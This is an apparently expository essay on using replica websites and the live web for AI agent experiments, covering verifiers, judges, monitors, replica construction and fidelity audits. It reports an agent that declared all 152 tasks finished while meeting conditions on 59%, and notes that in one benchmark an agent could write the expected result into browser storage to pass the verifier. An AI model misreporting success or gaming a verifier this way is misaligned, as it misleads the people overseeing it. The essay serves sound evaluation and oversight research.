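# Replica websites and the live internet as settings for AI agent experiments

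## What replicas and the live web offer an experimenter

An AI agent is a language model that uses a browser, a desktop or other tools to complete a task. At each step, it receives a view of the current page and chooses an action, such as clicking or typing, until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Researchers who want to know how well agents work, or how well people can supervise them, can run experiments on a replica or on the live web. A replica is a self-hosted site, application or desktop that stands in for a real service and that the researchers control. On the live web, the agent uses real sites run by third parties.

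An experimenter can reset a replica to its exact starting state between attempts and inspect its database to see what the agent did. The live web has the content, scale, interruptions and hostile material that agents encounter in real use, but the experimenter controls almost none of it. Studies of supervision depend on control more than most, so it is unclear how far their findings hold on the live web.

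### The parts of an experiment

A model acts on a website through a harness, the software that supplies its observations, carries out its actions and limits its steps, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the model developer Anthropic, separates the record of an attempt (here, a run) from its outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

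A verifier is a script that inspects that final state, or the agent's answer, to decide whether the run succeeded. When a script can't access the state, researchers often use a judge, a model that evaluates the run from its record. Judges make mistakes, and *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares their verdicts with the annotations of six experts, who marked whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or repeated actions without making progress. A monitor instead watches an agent and flags harmful or mistaken actions, ideally early enough for someone to step in.

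An oversight experiment tests how well people, judges or monitors assess or correct an agent, and it needs an outcome that the experimenter knows. For example, a supervisor who approves nine out of ten purchases has done excellently if the tenth was the only bad one, but poorly if four were bad. The experimenter cannot tell which from the approvals alone.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, built a design around the need for someone who can recognise the right result, following a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. In "sandwiching", researchers pick tasks at which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants supervise the model without expert help, and the experts score them at the end. In their own trial, the researchers replaced the experts with exam and reading questions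 that already had answer keys. People who could question an unreliable chat model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures the benefit of an oversight method by the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision, which also requires someone who can recognise the right result.

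In agent experiments, researchers often set the outcome in advance. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people work with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly failing or silently flawed, meaning that it was wrong but passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. The researchers could tell which confident participants had reviewed the output carefully only because they had set the outcomes themselves.

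Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, do something similar for monitors. They plant five behaviour changes in a software repository, and they accept a change only if the existing tests pass before and after it and a test written to detect it goes from pass to fail. Another part of their benchmark uses real coding sessions and treats the user's later complaint as the ground truth. This is probably the closest that work on monitors comes to a known outcome without planting one, but it covers only decisions that a user noticed and objected to.

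### One purchase in both settings

Suppose an agent must buy the cheapest electric kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres, is rated four stars or more, and arrives by Friday.

On a replica, the shop's products sit in a seeded database, a fixed set of records that the experimenter loads before each run. Before the agent starts, the experimenter can find the right kettle with one query that filters on the three conditions and sorts by price. After the run, the orders table shows the item, quantity, price and address. An order for a £26 kettle when one at £24 qualified shows that the agent overlooked something, and an order for a 1.2-litre kettle at £19 shows which condition it broke. Comparing the whole database before and after the run also reveals unrequested changes, such as a second order or a new default address.

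Checking only the final state doesn't show how an agent reached it. An agent that put three kettles in the basket and took two out leaves the same order as one that went straight to the right product. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, therefore built mock sites that log each meaningful event, with its parameters, as it happens. The logs also show that an agent's own report of success can be unreliable. One combination of model and harness declared all 152 tasks finished but had met the conditions on 59% of them. Results can be checked with this much certainty partly because the mock sites are small, with 42 products in the marketplace.

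On a live shop, the experimenter sees only the agent's side of the exchange, which includes the pages it received, the traffic between browser and server, and perhaps a confirmation email. From these, the experimenter can tell that an order went through and what was ordered. If the task was to buy the cheapest kettle, the experimenter can only infer whether the agent succeeded, because nobody outside the company can query the catalogue and the shop's search returns a ranked selection of it. The best available standard is the cheapest kettle that a careful person found at about the same time.

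*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on live sites, has a person complete every task first, and a judge then compares the agent's run with the human one. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of one model's runs and 85% of another's. That level of agreement may be enough to compare agents whose scores are far apart. It is much less adequate for an oversight experiment, which measures the supervisor's errors against the judge's verdicts, because errors in those verdicts can be just as common.

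When an agent that has bought a kettle repeats the task on a replica shop, the stock is restored and the first order is gone, though the agent may still click differently. Tasks that involve dates need some care even on a replica, because "by Friday" means a different date next week and booking pages don't accept past dates. Emelyanov and colleagues automatically shift all dates forward to keep such tasks solvable. On the live shop, the price, stock, ranking and page layout may all have changed, a bot check may have appeared, and the account's order history now includes the first kettle.

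### The range between the extremes

Few experiments use a fully frozen or fully live web. The most frozen setting is cached pages, as in Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 sites in which agents are scored on predicting the next action from stored snapshots. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *WebArena* that agents in such settings can reach only the states stored during collection. For example, an agent cannot view a list of kettles sorted by price unless someone saved the sorted page.

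Replayed traffic allows more interaction. A recorder saves a real server's responses in an archive file, and a replay tool later answers the browser from that file. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) examines this method for studies of web security and privacy. *WARC-Bench* (2025) turns each archive file into an agent environment and checks the result with code. The page's own scripts run, so menus open and fields accept text, but there is no server to work out a response to a new request. The example tasks in *WARC-Bench* are therefore short, such as setting a start date or filling in a spreadsheet cell.

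A replica site's server needs working software. Zhou and colleagues run open-source look-alikes of a shop, a forum and other sites, with data imported from their real counterparts. *WebHarbor* (2026) instead reconstructs 153 named websites, each only as far as its tasks require, because nobody can copy Amazon's catalogue or YouTube's video library. For desktop software, experimenters can run the actual applications in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can restore at will. OSWorld is the usual example, and according to Anthropic, its scripts inspect files, application settings and database contents after the agent stops.

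With a vendor-hosted test account, the agent uses the real commercial product on the vendor's servers, with practice data. The WorkArena benchmarks, for example, set their tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows. The experimenter can query the product's state through its interfaces but depends on the vendor for the software version and uptime.

Zhang and colleagues go further and run their agents on 144 live platforms. The software around the browser captures and blocks the final request, which would place the order or send the application, and lets everything else through. The method requires a single identifiable irreversible step, so they exclude tasks with several such steps, payments that they cannot safely intercept, and sites that demand a phone code or an identity document. Because the final request never reaches the site, the experimenters cannot learn whether the site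 would have accepted it.

The last option is unrestricted live access, which is less risky in practice than it sounds. The tasks in two well-known live benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, mainly involve looking up information, so agents have little opportunity to do damage.

### What "realistic" can mean

It helps to split realism into six components: appearance, function, content and scale, disturbance, hostile material, and real consequences. These set-ups are hard to rank from less to more real because each can be realistic in some components and not in others. For example, a virtual machine can run genuine applications but hold almost no content, and a cached page can look exactly like the original but not function.

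How a replica looks and how well it works can easily differ. In a pilot check of 26 reconstructed sites, *WebHarbor* found 13 with visual defects, such as pictures that did not match the product, and 14 with broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. Realistic content depends partly on including similar products. Buying a kettle is trivial if the shop has only one, so *WebHarbor* adds near misses, such as a 1.4-litre model or one that meets the requirements but costs slightly more. Adding near misses takes little work, but it is harder to reproduce the scale of a real shop, with thousands of irrelevant or badly labelled products.

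By disturbance I mean—

loosely—pop-ups, cookie dialogs, slow responses and server errors. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, complain that controlled environments are too clean in this respect and so overstate how robust agents are. Experimenters can add disturbance without touching the site. *WAREX* (2025) places a proxy between agent and server that delays some responses and replaces others with errors or pop-ups.

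Hostile material includes prompt injection (text planted in content the agent reads to redirect its behaviour) and dark patterns (designs that steer visitors towards choices against their interest). *SusBench* (2025) inserts dark patterns into pages through a browser extension. In both cases the experimenter knows where the trap is, which is ideal for scoring. But traps in a test suite don't change, as a real attacker's may, when agents learn to avoid them.

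An agent on the live web can spend real money, message strangers, and make lasting changes to accounts. Replicas prevent these consequences by design, and so does blocking the agent's final request on a live site.

Different findings depend on different components. A monitor that checks whether the agent bought the right kettle needs realistic content, but will probably work even if the page is ugly. A test of resistance to injected instructions needs realistic attacks more than a large catalogue.

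### Matched conditions and identical runs

Resetting a replica site gives each run the same conditions, which a fair comparison requires, but the runs can still differ. Zhou and colleagues describe their sites by a deterministic transition function, *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*, so the same action in the same state always produces the same next state. The agent's choice of action may vary, though, and one different click leads to a different page and from there to a different run.

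The remaining variation is large enough to mislead. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts. If this agent is equally good on the live web and the replica, a single pair of runs, one in each setting, will disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. One success on the replica and one failure on the real site is therefore hardly evidence of a gap. Experimenters on the live web can approximate matched conditions by repeating runs and pairing them closely in time, but they can't return a site to an earlier state.

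### Level, order and effect transfer

A result on a replica can transfer to the live web in three senses, so asking only whether it transfers is too coarse. Level transfer means that an agent's score is roughly the same on both. Order transfer means that agents rank in the same order on both. Effect transfer means that the benefit of an intervention, such as a monitor or a warning to the user, appears on the live web as well as on the replica. The following success rates are invented.

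| Agent | Replica | Live web |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 46% |
| B | 66% | 33% |
| C | 51% | 20% |

Order transfers here and level does not. Somebody choosing an agent could rely on the replica, while somebody promising customers an 80% success rate could not. (Three agents fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so a real study would want more of them.)

The table doesn't show whether effects transfer. Suppose a monitor that pauses agent B before payment raises its success on the replica from 66% to 76%. If it also raises live success from 33% to 43%, the effect has transferred in percentage points. But the share of failures prevented has roughly halved, from 29% to 15%, so anyone claiming effect transfer has to specify the scale. Live success might instead rise only to 34%, if most live failures come from bot checks that no monitor can fix. The ranking of the agents could stay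 the same in either case. Effect transfer usually matters most for research on oversight, and neither of the other two kinds of transfer guarantees it.

### Which setting should come first

Zhou and colleagues prioritize control, so they keep their sites off the live web, where bot checks and unpredictable content changes make it hard to compare systems fairly over time. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark on how agents cope with changing websites, adds that real redesigns happen too slowly for live study to be practical, and that the underlying data may also change and make the answer key wrong. Together these points make a strong case for replicas when the aim is to identify what caused a difference.

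Zhang and colleagues prioritise the realism of live sites, arguing that self-hosted sites lack the instability and variety of production websites. The best of their eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of their tasks, which they note is far below what such models score on established benchmarks. The comparison is weaker than it looks because their tasks involve long forms and purchases, so the lower score reflects harder tasks as well as a harder setting. They also count a run as a failure if a site's defences stopped it, which is appropriate for measuring whether a customer gets what they asked for but misleading about the model's competence.

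Yuan and colleagues hope to avoid choosing between replicas and the live web by generating self-contained sites with built-in disturbances, but these sites can include only the disturbances that someone thought of.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the most careful statement of the middle position in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, published in February 2026 and since revised. They ask anyone who reports a score to declare what is being compared (a model inside a fixed harness, or a complete agent system) and which surrounding conditions were fixed, matched or deliberately varied. Scores of 62 and 58 on the same benchmark support different conclusions depending on the answers. They respond to the objection that sandboxes sacrifice realism by arguing that a comparison of models needs matched conditions, not identical runs, and that both seeded simulators and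 repeated, paired live runs can provide a form of control, though for different claims. They see controlled and live evaluations as complementary evidence, and think each claim should name its setting, as in "agent A beat agent B *on this replica, with this data*".

This is a sound rule for wording results, but it does not establish when a result from one setting can be expected in the other. Zhu and colleagues leave the extension to safety-focused evaluations for further study. Oversight experiments complicate their scheme in at least one way, because they test the supervisor or monitor, and the agent becomes one of the test conditions along with the website. Any claim about a monitor therefore has to specify which agent it monitored and on which website.

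## How replica websites and desktops are built

A browser receives a website's pages, images and scripts, but not the server software or the database behind them, so the builder of a replica has to replace those parts. The builder can run different software that does a similar job, write a new server (by hand or with a coding agent), or store the real server's replies and play them back. The choice determines what happens when an agent does something the builder did not expect. This matters a great deal for oversight experiments, because the mistakes a supervisor should catch are often unexpected actions.

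### Open-source look-alikes

Zhou and colleagues decided what to include in WebArena by sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories. They built one site for each of the four most prominent categories: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system (here, the back office of an online shop). The shop and its back office run on Magento, an open-source e-commerce package from Adobe, and the forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit. GitLab publishes its code, so the code-hosting replica could use the same software as the original.

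Most of these sites contain data from real ones. The shop has about 90,000 products in more than 300 categories. The forum has 95 communities, 127,390 posts and 661,781 users, and the code host has 300 repositories. The map covers only the northeastern United States because of storage limits. Many of the forum communities are about cities in that region, so tasks that send an agent from the forum to the map can still have an answer.

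The accounts also need a history. The shop's customer has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so a task can require the agent to find out when the user last bought shampoo. A stored cookie logs the agent in.

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are sentences with blanks that the writers filled in about three different ways each. An agent that fails one version of a template will probably fail the others, so the 812 tasks provide less information about an agent than 812 unrelated tasks would.

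Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the software and its data. To reset a site, the experimenter deletes the running copy and starts a new one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou and colleagues note that tasks which only look up information don't need a reset. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) object that WebArena and its closest descendants keep their state from one task to the next, so a change made in one task can contaminate a later one. WebArena allows resets but doesn't enforce them. In an oversight experiment, a leftover order from an earlier run could easily look like the current agent's mistake, so resetting every time seems safer.

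WebArena-Pro has 20 applications, each of which starts fresh for every task, and 300 tasks, each with its own template. Mattermost replaces the messaging service Slack, Penpot replaces the design tool Figma, and Metabase replaces Power BI, Microsoft's software for business dashboards. Kerboua and colleagues note that the commercial product's name indicates only which pattern of work the application reproduces, and that the application's data and features may differ. About a third of the tasks (96) require two or more applications, and 79 involve audio or video.

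They run a model-based agent on each candidate task and discard the task if the agent solves it at the first attempt. A second person then confirms on the running application that the remaining tasks are feasible. The filter removes trivial tasks, but it also makes the set harder than an ordinary sample of office work, so its success rates probably understate how often an agent would succeed at the work these applications represent.

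The main advantage of look-alikes is that they run working software, which responds to mistakes as well as to correct actions. If an agent deletes the wrong repository, the experimenter can see that it is gone. However, look-alikes don't resemble any particular site, and builders can only make them for kinds of site that have decent open-source software.

### Hand-made copies of named sites

In *REAL*, Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) built their own versions of 11 well-known consumer sites, with 112 tasks across the set. Airbnb became Staynb, Amazon became Omnizon and LinkedIn became NetworkIn. The team fixed every price, stock level, message, date and time zone so that they are the same in every run, and used AI-generated data where they needed filler. Agents start logged in, and the copies have no CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) or bot detection.

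Unusually, each of these copies keeps its records in the browser's local storage, a small store that the browser maintains for each site. Visiting a special address clears it. The verifier compares the contents before and after the run. Garg and colleagues host the copies publicly, so researchers have nothing to install. Researchers can also add delays or errors through settings in the web address, which an airline would not do on its live site for an experiment.

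This design has two drawbacks for anyone studying oversight. The state exists only in one agent's browser, so no other customer can take the last room while the agent is deciding. More seriously, the harness gives agents unrestricted access to the browser, including the records that the verifier reads. An agent could in principle write the expected result into local storage without making the booking, and the verifier would accept it. Garg and colleagues criticise WebArena for allowing shortcuts that don't exist on real sites, but their own design appears to allow one too. An experimenter could prevent this by restricting the agent to clicks and typing.

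### Reconstruction by coding agents

Eleven sites is a small sample of the web, but writing hundreds by hand would take a very long time. Several groups have therefore used coding agents, models that write, run and correct software, to do the programming.

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave a coding agent screenshots of a real site and had it produce the application's code, a database, and a Python toolkit for querying the database. The agent then opened the new site in a browser, looked for faults and fixed them. This system, VeriEnv, produced 149 sites and 7,400 tasks. Building a site and writing its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

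The toolkit lets a model write both a task and its answer key, with no person involved. For example, one task on a copy of apartments.com asks for the first listing in Columbus, Ohio, after sorting by price. A five-line program runs that search and stores the first result's name and price as the correct answer. However, a fault in the toolkit's search would carry over into the answer key.

Four graduate students checked a sample and judged that in 76% of cases the automatic checks correctly decided whether a task was complete. The most common cause of error was that resetting the database refilled it with different random data, which defeats the main purpose of a replica. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the answer programs reliably finds and fixes such errors. This is plausible, but an experimenter has to remember to do it.

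Screenshots also show very little of what a site does when someone clicks. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnything*, address this by having their system explore the live site before it builds anything. It collects the structure of each page, the files that the page uses, and a record of behaviour in the form

(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁),

where *o*ₜ is what the page showed before an action, *a*ₜ is the action, and *o*ₜ₊₁ is what the page showed afterwards. A page with its menu closed and the same page with its menu open count as separate states, even though the address is the same.

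After the builder finishes a version, the system freezes it and a separate checking agent, which cannot edit the code, tests it against the evidence. (Xie and colleagues call this agent a verifier, but it checks the copy of the site, not an agent's run.) If the evidence shows what should have happened, the builder receives the action, the expected result and the actual result, and repairs the fault. If the evidence is insufficient, the system returns to the real site to collect more. In a copy of Figma, for instance, the comment box appeared in the wrong place and with the wrong styling. Earlier recordings showed where it belonged, so the builder could correct it without another visit to the real site.

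Xie and colleagues report some evidence that the separate check is useful. Among 229 pairs of reports from builder and checker, the builder had passed its own work in 219, while the checker found well-supported discrepancies in 39. But they describe only one of those 39 comparisons as strictly matched to the same version of the site, so we can't tell from these figures how many faults the builder missed in the version it tested. Both did examine the same copy of a site called Stashmedia. The builder's check of images and other files passed there, although some images still came from outside servers and others were broken.

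The system has produced 244 sites. Xie and colleagues analysed 85 build histories and report no manual programming or repair of individual sites in them. They count any site that has a distinct identity and a home page recorded as available, but they tested fidelity and function only on subsets, so the total is hard to compare with those from projects in which people inspected every site.

The recorded model costs total $220.62 for 84 sites, with a mean of $2.63 and a median of $1.60 per site. Xie and colleagues call this a lower bound because it excludes the cost of running the system and some model calls that had no recorded price.

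### One site through the WebHarbor loop

For *WebHarbor*, 57 volunteers worked with coding agents over about five months to produce 153 sites and 3,518 tasks. The project has published sample tasks and the prompts for its five building stages. These show how a site such as Compass, which lists homes for sale, would be built.

The tasks determine how much of the site to build. In one Compass task, the user David Kim wants a new collection called "Austin top picks" that contains exactly two named homes. The agent must log in, create the collection, open its share page and report the code shown there. The replica therefore needs accounts, pages for both homes, collections that persist and a working share page, but this task doesn't require listings in other cities, such as Chicago.

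To copy a website, a coding agent visits the live site in a real browser and records its pages, menus, searches and forms. The agent is instructed not to rely on simple download tools, which would miss content that appears only after a page's scripts run. It then writes a web application with a single-file database and downloads photographs and brand images from the original site. Every visible filter, tab and form in the copy has to do something.

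**Writing tasks.** The prompt for this stage specifies 15 to 20 tasks that cover the site's main functions. At least two must be ambiguous enough that the agent has to ask the user which item they mean. For example, if David had two similar collections, an agent told to share "my Austin collection" would need to ask which one he meant. These tasks are useful for studying supervision because guessing is a mistake even when the guess is right.

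The coding agent attempts each task through the browser and stops at the first failure. If a task needs a share page that does not exist, for example, the agent writes one, resets the site and repeats the task from the beginning. It also restarts the site without resetting it to confirm that saved changes survive.

To remove shortcuts, the coding agent then adds near misses, which are wrong answers that resemble the right one. For David's task, these could be other homes in Austin. The prompt requires at least five near misses per task and at least six results for a natural search. The agent must also check that no heading, count or sort order reveals the answer, and that changing a detail in one place changes it everywhere else it appears.

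**Freezing the data.** After a reset, the database file has to match the original byte for byte. A save can alter the file's internal bookkeeping even when no records change, so the functions that load the data must exit without writing to it if the database already has its records. This stage also creates four standard users with realistic histories.

Human reviewers then compare the copy with the real site, carry out each task and send a list of faults back to the coding agent. An average site goes through two or three rounds of one to two hours each. Reviewers also develop the verifier, which compares the database before and after a run. For David's task, such a verifier would accept a run that created a new collection containing the two homes and reject one that also changed his profile.

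A replica lacks some of the original site's features. *WebHarbor* approximates interactive maps and live tickers or replaces them with static versions, which is a loss on a property site, where many people start with the map. Its sites average about 37 pages each. They work for an agent that stays close to the intended tasks, but an agent that strays may reach a dead end within a few clicks.

The review figures imply very roughly 300 to 900 hours of work across the 153 sites, excluding the time contributors spent guiding the coding agents. The model costs for VeriEnv and WebAnything are a few dollars per site. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that checking a replica now costs more than coding it. It is still unclear whether automatic checks can replace human review. On the five sites where Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches, WebAnything's copies looked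 closer to the originals, but WebHarbor's passed more functional tests.

### Replaying captured traffic

A builder can record a real server instead of writing one. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) did this in *World of Bits*. They paid online workers to write tasks and demonstrate them on real websites, and stored the traffic between browser and server to make what they call an offline approximation of each site. *WARC-Bench* does the same with a standard web archive format. Its 438 tasks draw on recordings of 29 real sites and on 62 generated sites, but its 200 test tasks use only the real ones. Adding another site requires only another recording, and pages look exactly as they did when recorded if the recording captured all their parts.

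Replay runs into difficulty when an agent does something that nobody did during the recording. A replay tool is essentially a table of recorded requests and their replies. Suppose someone recorded a shop while searching for "kettle" and opening two results. If the agent searches for "kettle 1.5 litres", the browser sends a request that isn't in the table. The real shop would search its catalogue to produce the reply, but the recorder never received the catalogue. The replay server in WARC-Bench displays an error when a request has no recorded reply.

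Recording more searches helps only up to a point, because a real server's reply depends on two things:

reply = *f*(request, state).

A shopping basket page has the same address before and after the customer adds a kettle, but its contents should change. A table that matches on the request alone can't determine which version to return. It could store both versions in the order they occurred, but that works only if the agent repeats the recorded steps in the same order.

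Replay sometimes fails even for an action that was recorded. Many requests contain a timestamp, a random number or a session code, so the same click produces a different request the next day. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) also record and replay traffic in *Weblica*, a project at Apple. *MintAct* (2026), which trains a visual agent in Weblica's environments, explains that fixed rules strip out these changing values so that new requests match the recorded ones. The rules need some care, because one that removed everything resembling a date could treat requests for Friday and Monday delivery as identical.

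In *MintAct*, Kar and colleagues combine replayed recordings of real websites with websites that a language model generates. They report that the generated sites handle interactions that change stored data, and that all 10,000 reinforcement learning tasks (tasks from which the model learns by trial and reward) come from these sites. The recordings show how real pages look and how people move between them. This division seems sensible, but it means that no site in the collection both looks like the original and saves the changes an agent makes.

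In oversight experiments, replay can also make agents and their monitors look better at catching mistakes than they are. The people who make a recording usually carry out the task correctly, so mistaken actions are the least likely to have a recorded response. An agent that makes a mistake may then see an error page that the real site would never have shown, which alerts both the agent and any monitor that something is wrong. Recordings are much better suited to testing whether a judge can read a real page, but the selection of sites is still skewed because sites that block robots or use Cloudflare, a service that screens visitors, are often impossible to archive.

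### Desktops and workplaces

Virtual machines run the actual programs, so most of the work in building a desktop environment is creating a believable starting state, which might include a half-finished workbook, a full mailbox or a particular set of preferences. Kerboua and colleagues count 369 tasks across nine application domains in OSWorld.

*Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a Microsoft project that trains agents to use desktops, builds each task from an instruction, a setup script and a list of success criteria. Small programs called preparers create the necessary files, such as a workbook or a profile for the email program Thunderbird that already contains messages. The setup script then puts the files in place and opens the applications. Automatic checks compare each file with the task's specification and confirm that the instruction, setup and criteria agree with one another.

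The order of setup steps can matter. A running browser keeps some settings in memory and writes them to disk when it closes, so if a script edits the settings file while the browser is open, the browser may overwrite the changes. The agent would then start from a different state than the one the experimenter recorded, and any judgement of its errors would be based on the wrong starting state.

Reusing procedures makes tasks cheaper to build. An authoring agent builds one procedure for each skill, such as a particular operation in a spreadsheet, and the system combines these procedures to generate new tasks. *Mage-VL-Cowork* reports 293,806 tasks from 6,915 skills, with recurring costs per task 82.6% lower. The tradeoff is that a model judges success against the written criteria, which may be good enough for filtering training data but reintroduces the uncertain verdicts that replicas are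 supposed to avoid.

Restoring a virtual machine resets only what is inside it. If a task asks the agent to copy prices from a live website into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet returns to its starting state but the website does not, so the experiment is not fully controlled. For such tasks, the Microsoft team supplies self-hosted sites, including extended versions of WebHarbor's replicas that reload their original database before every run.

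A similar problem arises in workplace environments, where a task can involve several programs. Kerboua and colleagues describe TheAgentCompany as a simulated small company with a few internal services and 175 tasks, which gives partial credit for unfinished work. If an agent uploads a file to one service and announces it in another, a proper reset has to remove both the file and the message. If the message remained, the next agent could read about a file that no longer exists.

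WorkArena's agents use ServiceNow itself, so nobody has to build a replica. The original benchmark has 19,912 task instances generated from 33 templates, and its successor, WorkArena++, adds 682 longer tasks that combine simpler ones. WorkArena++ also generates a correct sequence of actions for its tasks automatically, so an experimenter can see where an agent first departed from a known solution. However, Kerboua and colleagues report that the two benchmarks only partially isolate tasks from one another, and both cover only one company's product. They are good for studying how to supervise agents in office software but offer little evidence about an agent that moves between unfamiliar sites.

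### Rights in copied sites

Copying a website can involve several people's rights. Software licences cover the programs, copyright may protect photographs and text, and trademark law may protect names and logos. Builders can use open-source look-alikes, whose licences generally allow anyone to run the software, but copyright may still protect the forum posts, product pictures and reviews that builders import from real sites.

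Garg and colleagues deliberately made their copies resemble the originals but changed the names, which avoids using the originals' trademarks outright. *WebHarbor* keeps the real names, and in its first prompt it tells the coding agent to collect real images and brand material. The collection contains 201,946 images, some of them substitutes from public sources. In its ethics statement, *WebHarbor* acknowledges that designs, trademarks and images may belong to third parties. It says the environments are for research and benchmarking, not commercial replication, and tells anyone who reuses the material to respect the applicable licences.

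Disclosing the problem in this way does not resolve it. A research purpose can support an exception under some countries' copyright laws, but it is not permission from the owner, and publishing copied images generally carries more legal risk than using them privately. Xie and colleagues restrict their system to permitted access and refer to authorised captures, but permission to view or log in to a site does not obviously include permission to distribute a working copy.

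A cautious builder could replace the images, change the names and keep the copy private, but each step has a scientific drawback. Other researchers can't check results from a private replica. An agent that arrives at a shop called "Omnizon" also has an obvious reason to suspect that the shop isn't real, and may behave differently than it would on a real one.

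## Audits comparing replicas with the original sites

Builders usually check that a replica supports its intended tasks, but finding out how closely the rest of it matches the original requires an audit against the source site. Xie and colleagues audited their own WebAnything replicas and those from two other projects, WebHarbor and VeriEnv, in unusual detail.

### What the similarity scores measure

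The audit uses three automatic scores, each of which equals 1 for a perfect match. Pixel similarity compares two screenshots point by point. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the score is

pixel similarity = 1 − (average difference in colour value ÷ 255).

This score overstates similarity because most web pages are largely background. If black text covers 8% of a white page, a blank white page scores 0.92 against it.

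SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two screenshots, here seven pixels square, and averages the results. For a window *x* in one screenshot and the matching window *y* in the other,

SSIM(*x*, *y*) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)],

where μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance (how much the brightness varies), σₓᵧ is the covariance (how far the two windows vary together), and the constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. SSIM is better than pixel similarity at detecting missing text and pictures. It also penalises harmless shifts, such as a banner that pushes everything down by 20 pixels. But changing a price from £24 to £26 affects only a few hundred of the roughly 1.4 million windows in a screenshot, so the score barely moves.

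Text F1 ignores appearance and compares the words and punctuation marks on the two pages. Precision is the share of the copy's words that also occur in the original, and recall is the share of the original's words that also occur in the copy. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A copy with precision 0.8 and recall 0.6 scores about 0.69. The score ignores pictures and word order. An otherwise exact copy that swaps the prices of two kettles still scores 1, even though a different kettle is now the cheaper one.

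A copy can have high pixel similarity to the original page even when its text is different. In one of the audit's smaller comparisons, covering four LinkedIn pages, the WebAnything and VeriEnv copies both had a pixel similarity of at least 0.94, although the reference pages contained personalised Chinese content and some of the copies contained invented English text.

### Five sites compared on appearance and function

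The main comparison covers 14 page states from five sites that both WebAnything and WebHarbor copied: Apple, arXiv, the Cambridge Dictionary, ESPN and Hugging Face Papers. Separate tests on the same five sites check whether functions such as search, forms and saved changes work.

| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.924 | 0.808 |
| SSIM | 0.790 | 0.626 |
| Text F1 | 0.854 | 0.262 |
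| Pages with severe visible differences | 0 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

The count of severe differences comes from a blind audit. Three annotators saw each original page with unlabelled copies from WebAnything and WebHarbor in random order. They judged WebAnything's copy closer overall on 12 pages and called the other two ties. They also judged which copy better preserved information that might affect an agent's decisions, choosing WebAnything's on 10 pages and WebHarbor's on one, with three ties. They settled the final labels by discussion, so the results don't show how often they would have agreed independently.

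The text scores are much less reliable than the annotators' verdicts. Xie and colleagues extracted the original pages' text with JavaScript off, but the copies' text with it on. If a site's scripts load much of its text, the reference text lacks words that visitors see, and a complete copy scores lower on precision for including them. A replica also gets a lower text F1 score for using different but equally plausible content, though the difference may not matter for an experiment.

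The saved reference pages for Apple and ESPN had rendering defects, and excluding those two sites shrinks the gap in SSIM from 0.16 to 0.12. WebHarbor's copy of an arXiv abstract page appears to have returned a "not found" error, yet it scored slightly higher on SSIM than WebAnything's copy, at 0.655 against 0.631.

The order is reversed on the tests of function, where WebHarbor's copies did not pass seven tests and WebAnything's did not pass 11. That difference is too small to show that WebHarbor's sites work better in general. The failures were mostly due to missing functions. Ten of WebAnything's 11 and all seven of WebHarbor's never ran because the site lacked the function or something blocked the test.

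Xie and colleagues built one of the two systems, chose the measures and ran the comparison. They published the tests on which their system came second, which makes their report more credible, but an outside group needs to repeat the visual result before it can be considered settled.

The audit also included a comparison with the current live sites, using 12 page states chosen in advance from five sites. Eight were unavailable because the site refused access, presented a challenge or showed a public page where the copy showed a logged-in one. Only three pages loaded properly on the live site and in both copies being compared. WebAnything's pixel similarity was 0.70 on the two Coursera pages and 0.64 on the Weather.com homepage. Neither site was among the five in the saved-page comparison, so the lower scores don't measure how fast copies go out of date, but they suggest that a high score against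 a saved page may not hold against the current site.

### Why a page can look right and behave wrongly

A screenshot records one state of a site, but the site's behaviour includes what every action does in every state. A listings page with ten on/off filters has 1,024 (2¹⁰) filter combinations, and a builder who matches the unfiltered page has matched only one of them.

Some faults become visible only when someone uses the site. In an early WebAnything copy of the travel site Ctrip, favourites, booking drafts and the reset function failed because the software could not write to its storage. In a copy of the website of ACCA, an accountancy body, a cookie banner intercepted clicks on 11 controls. The builder had checked 334 controls and reported that all of them passed.

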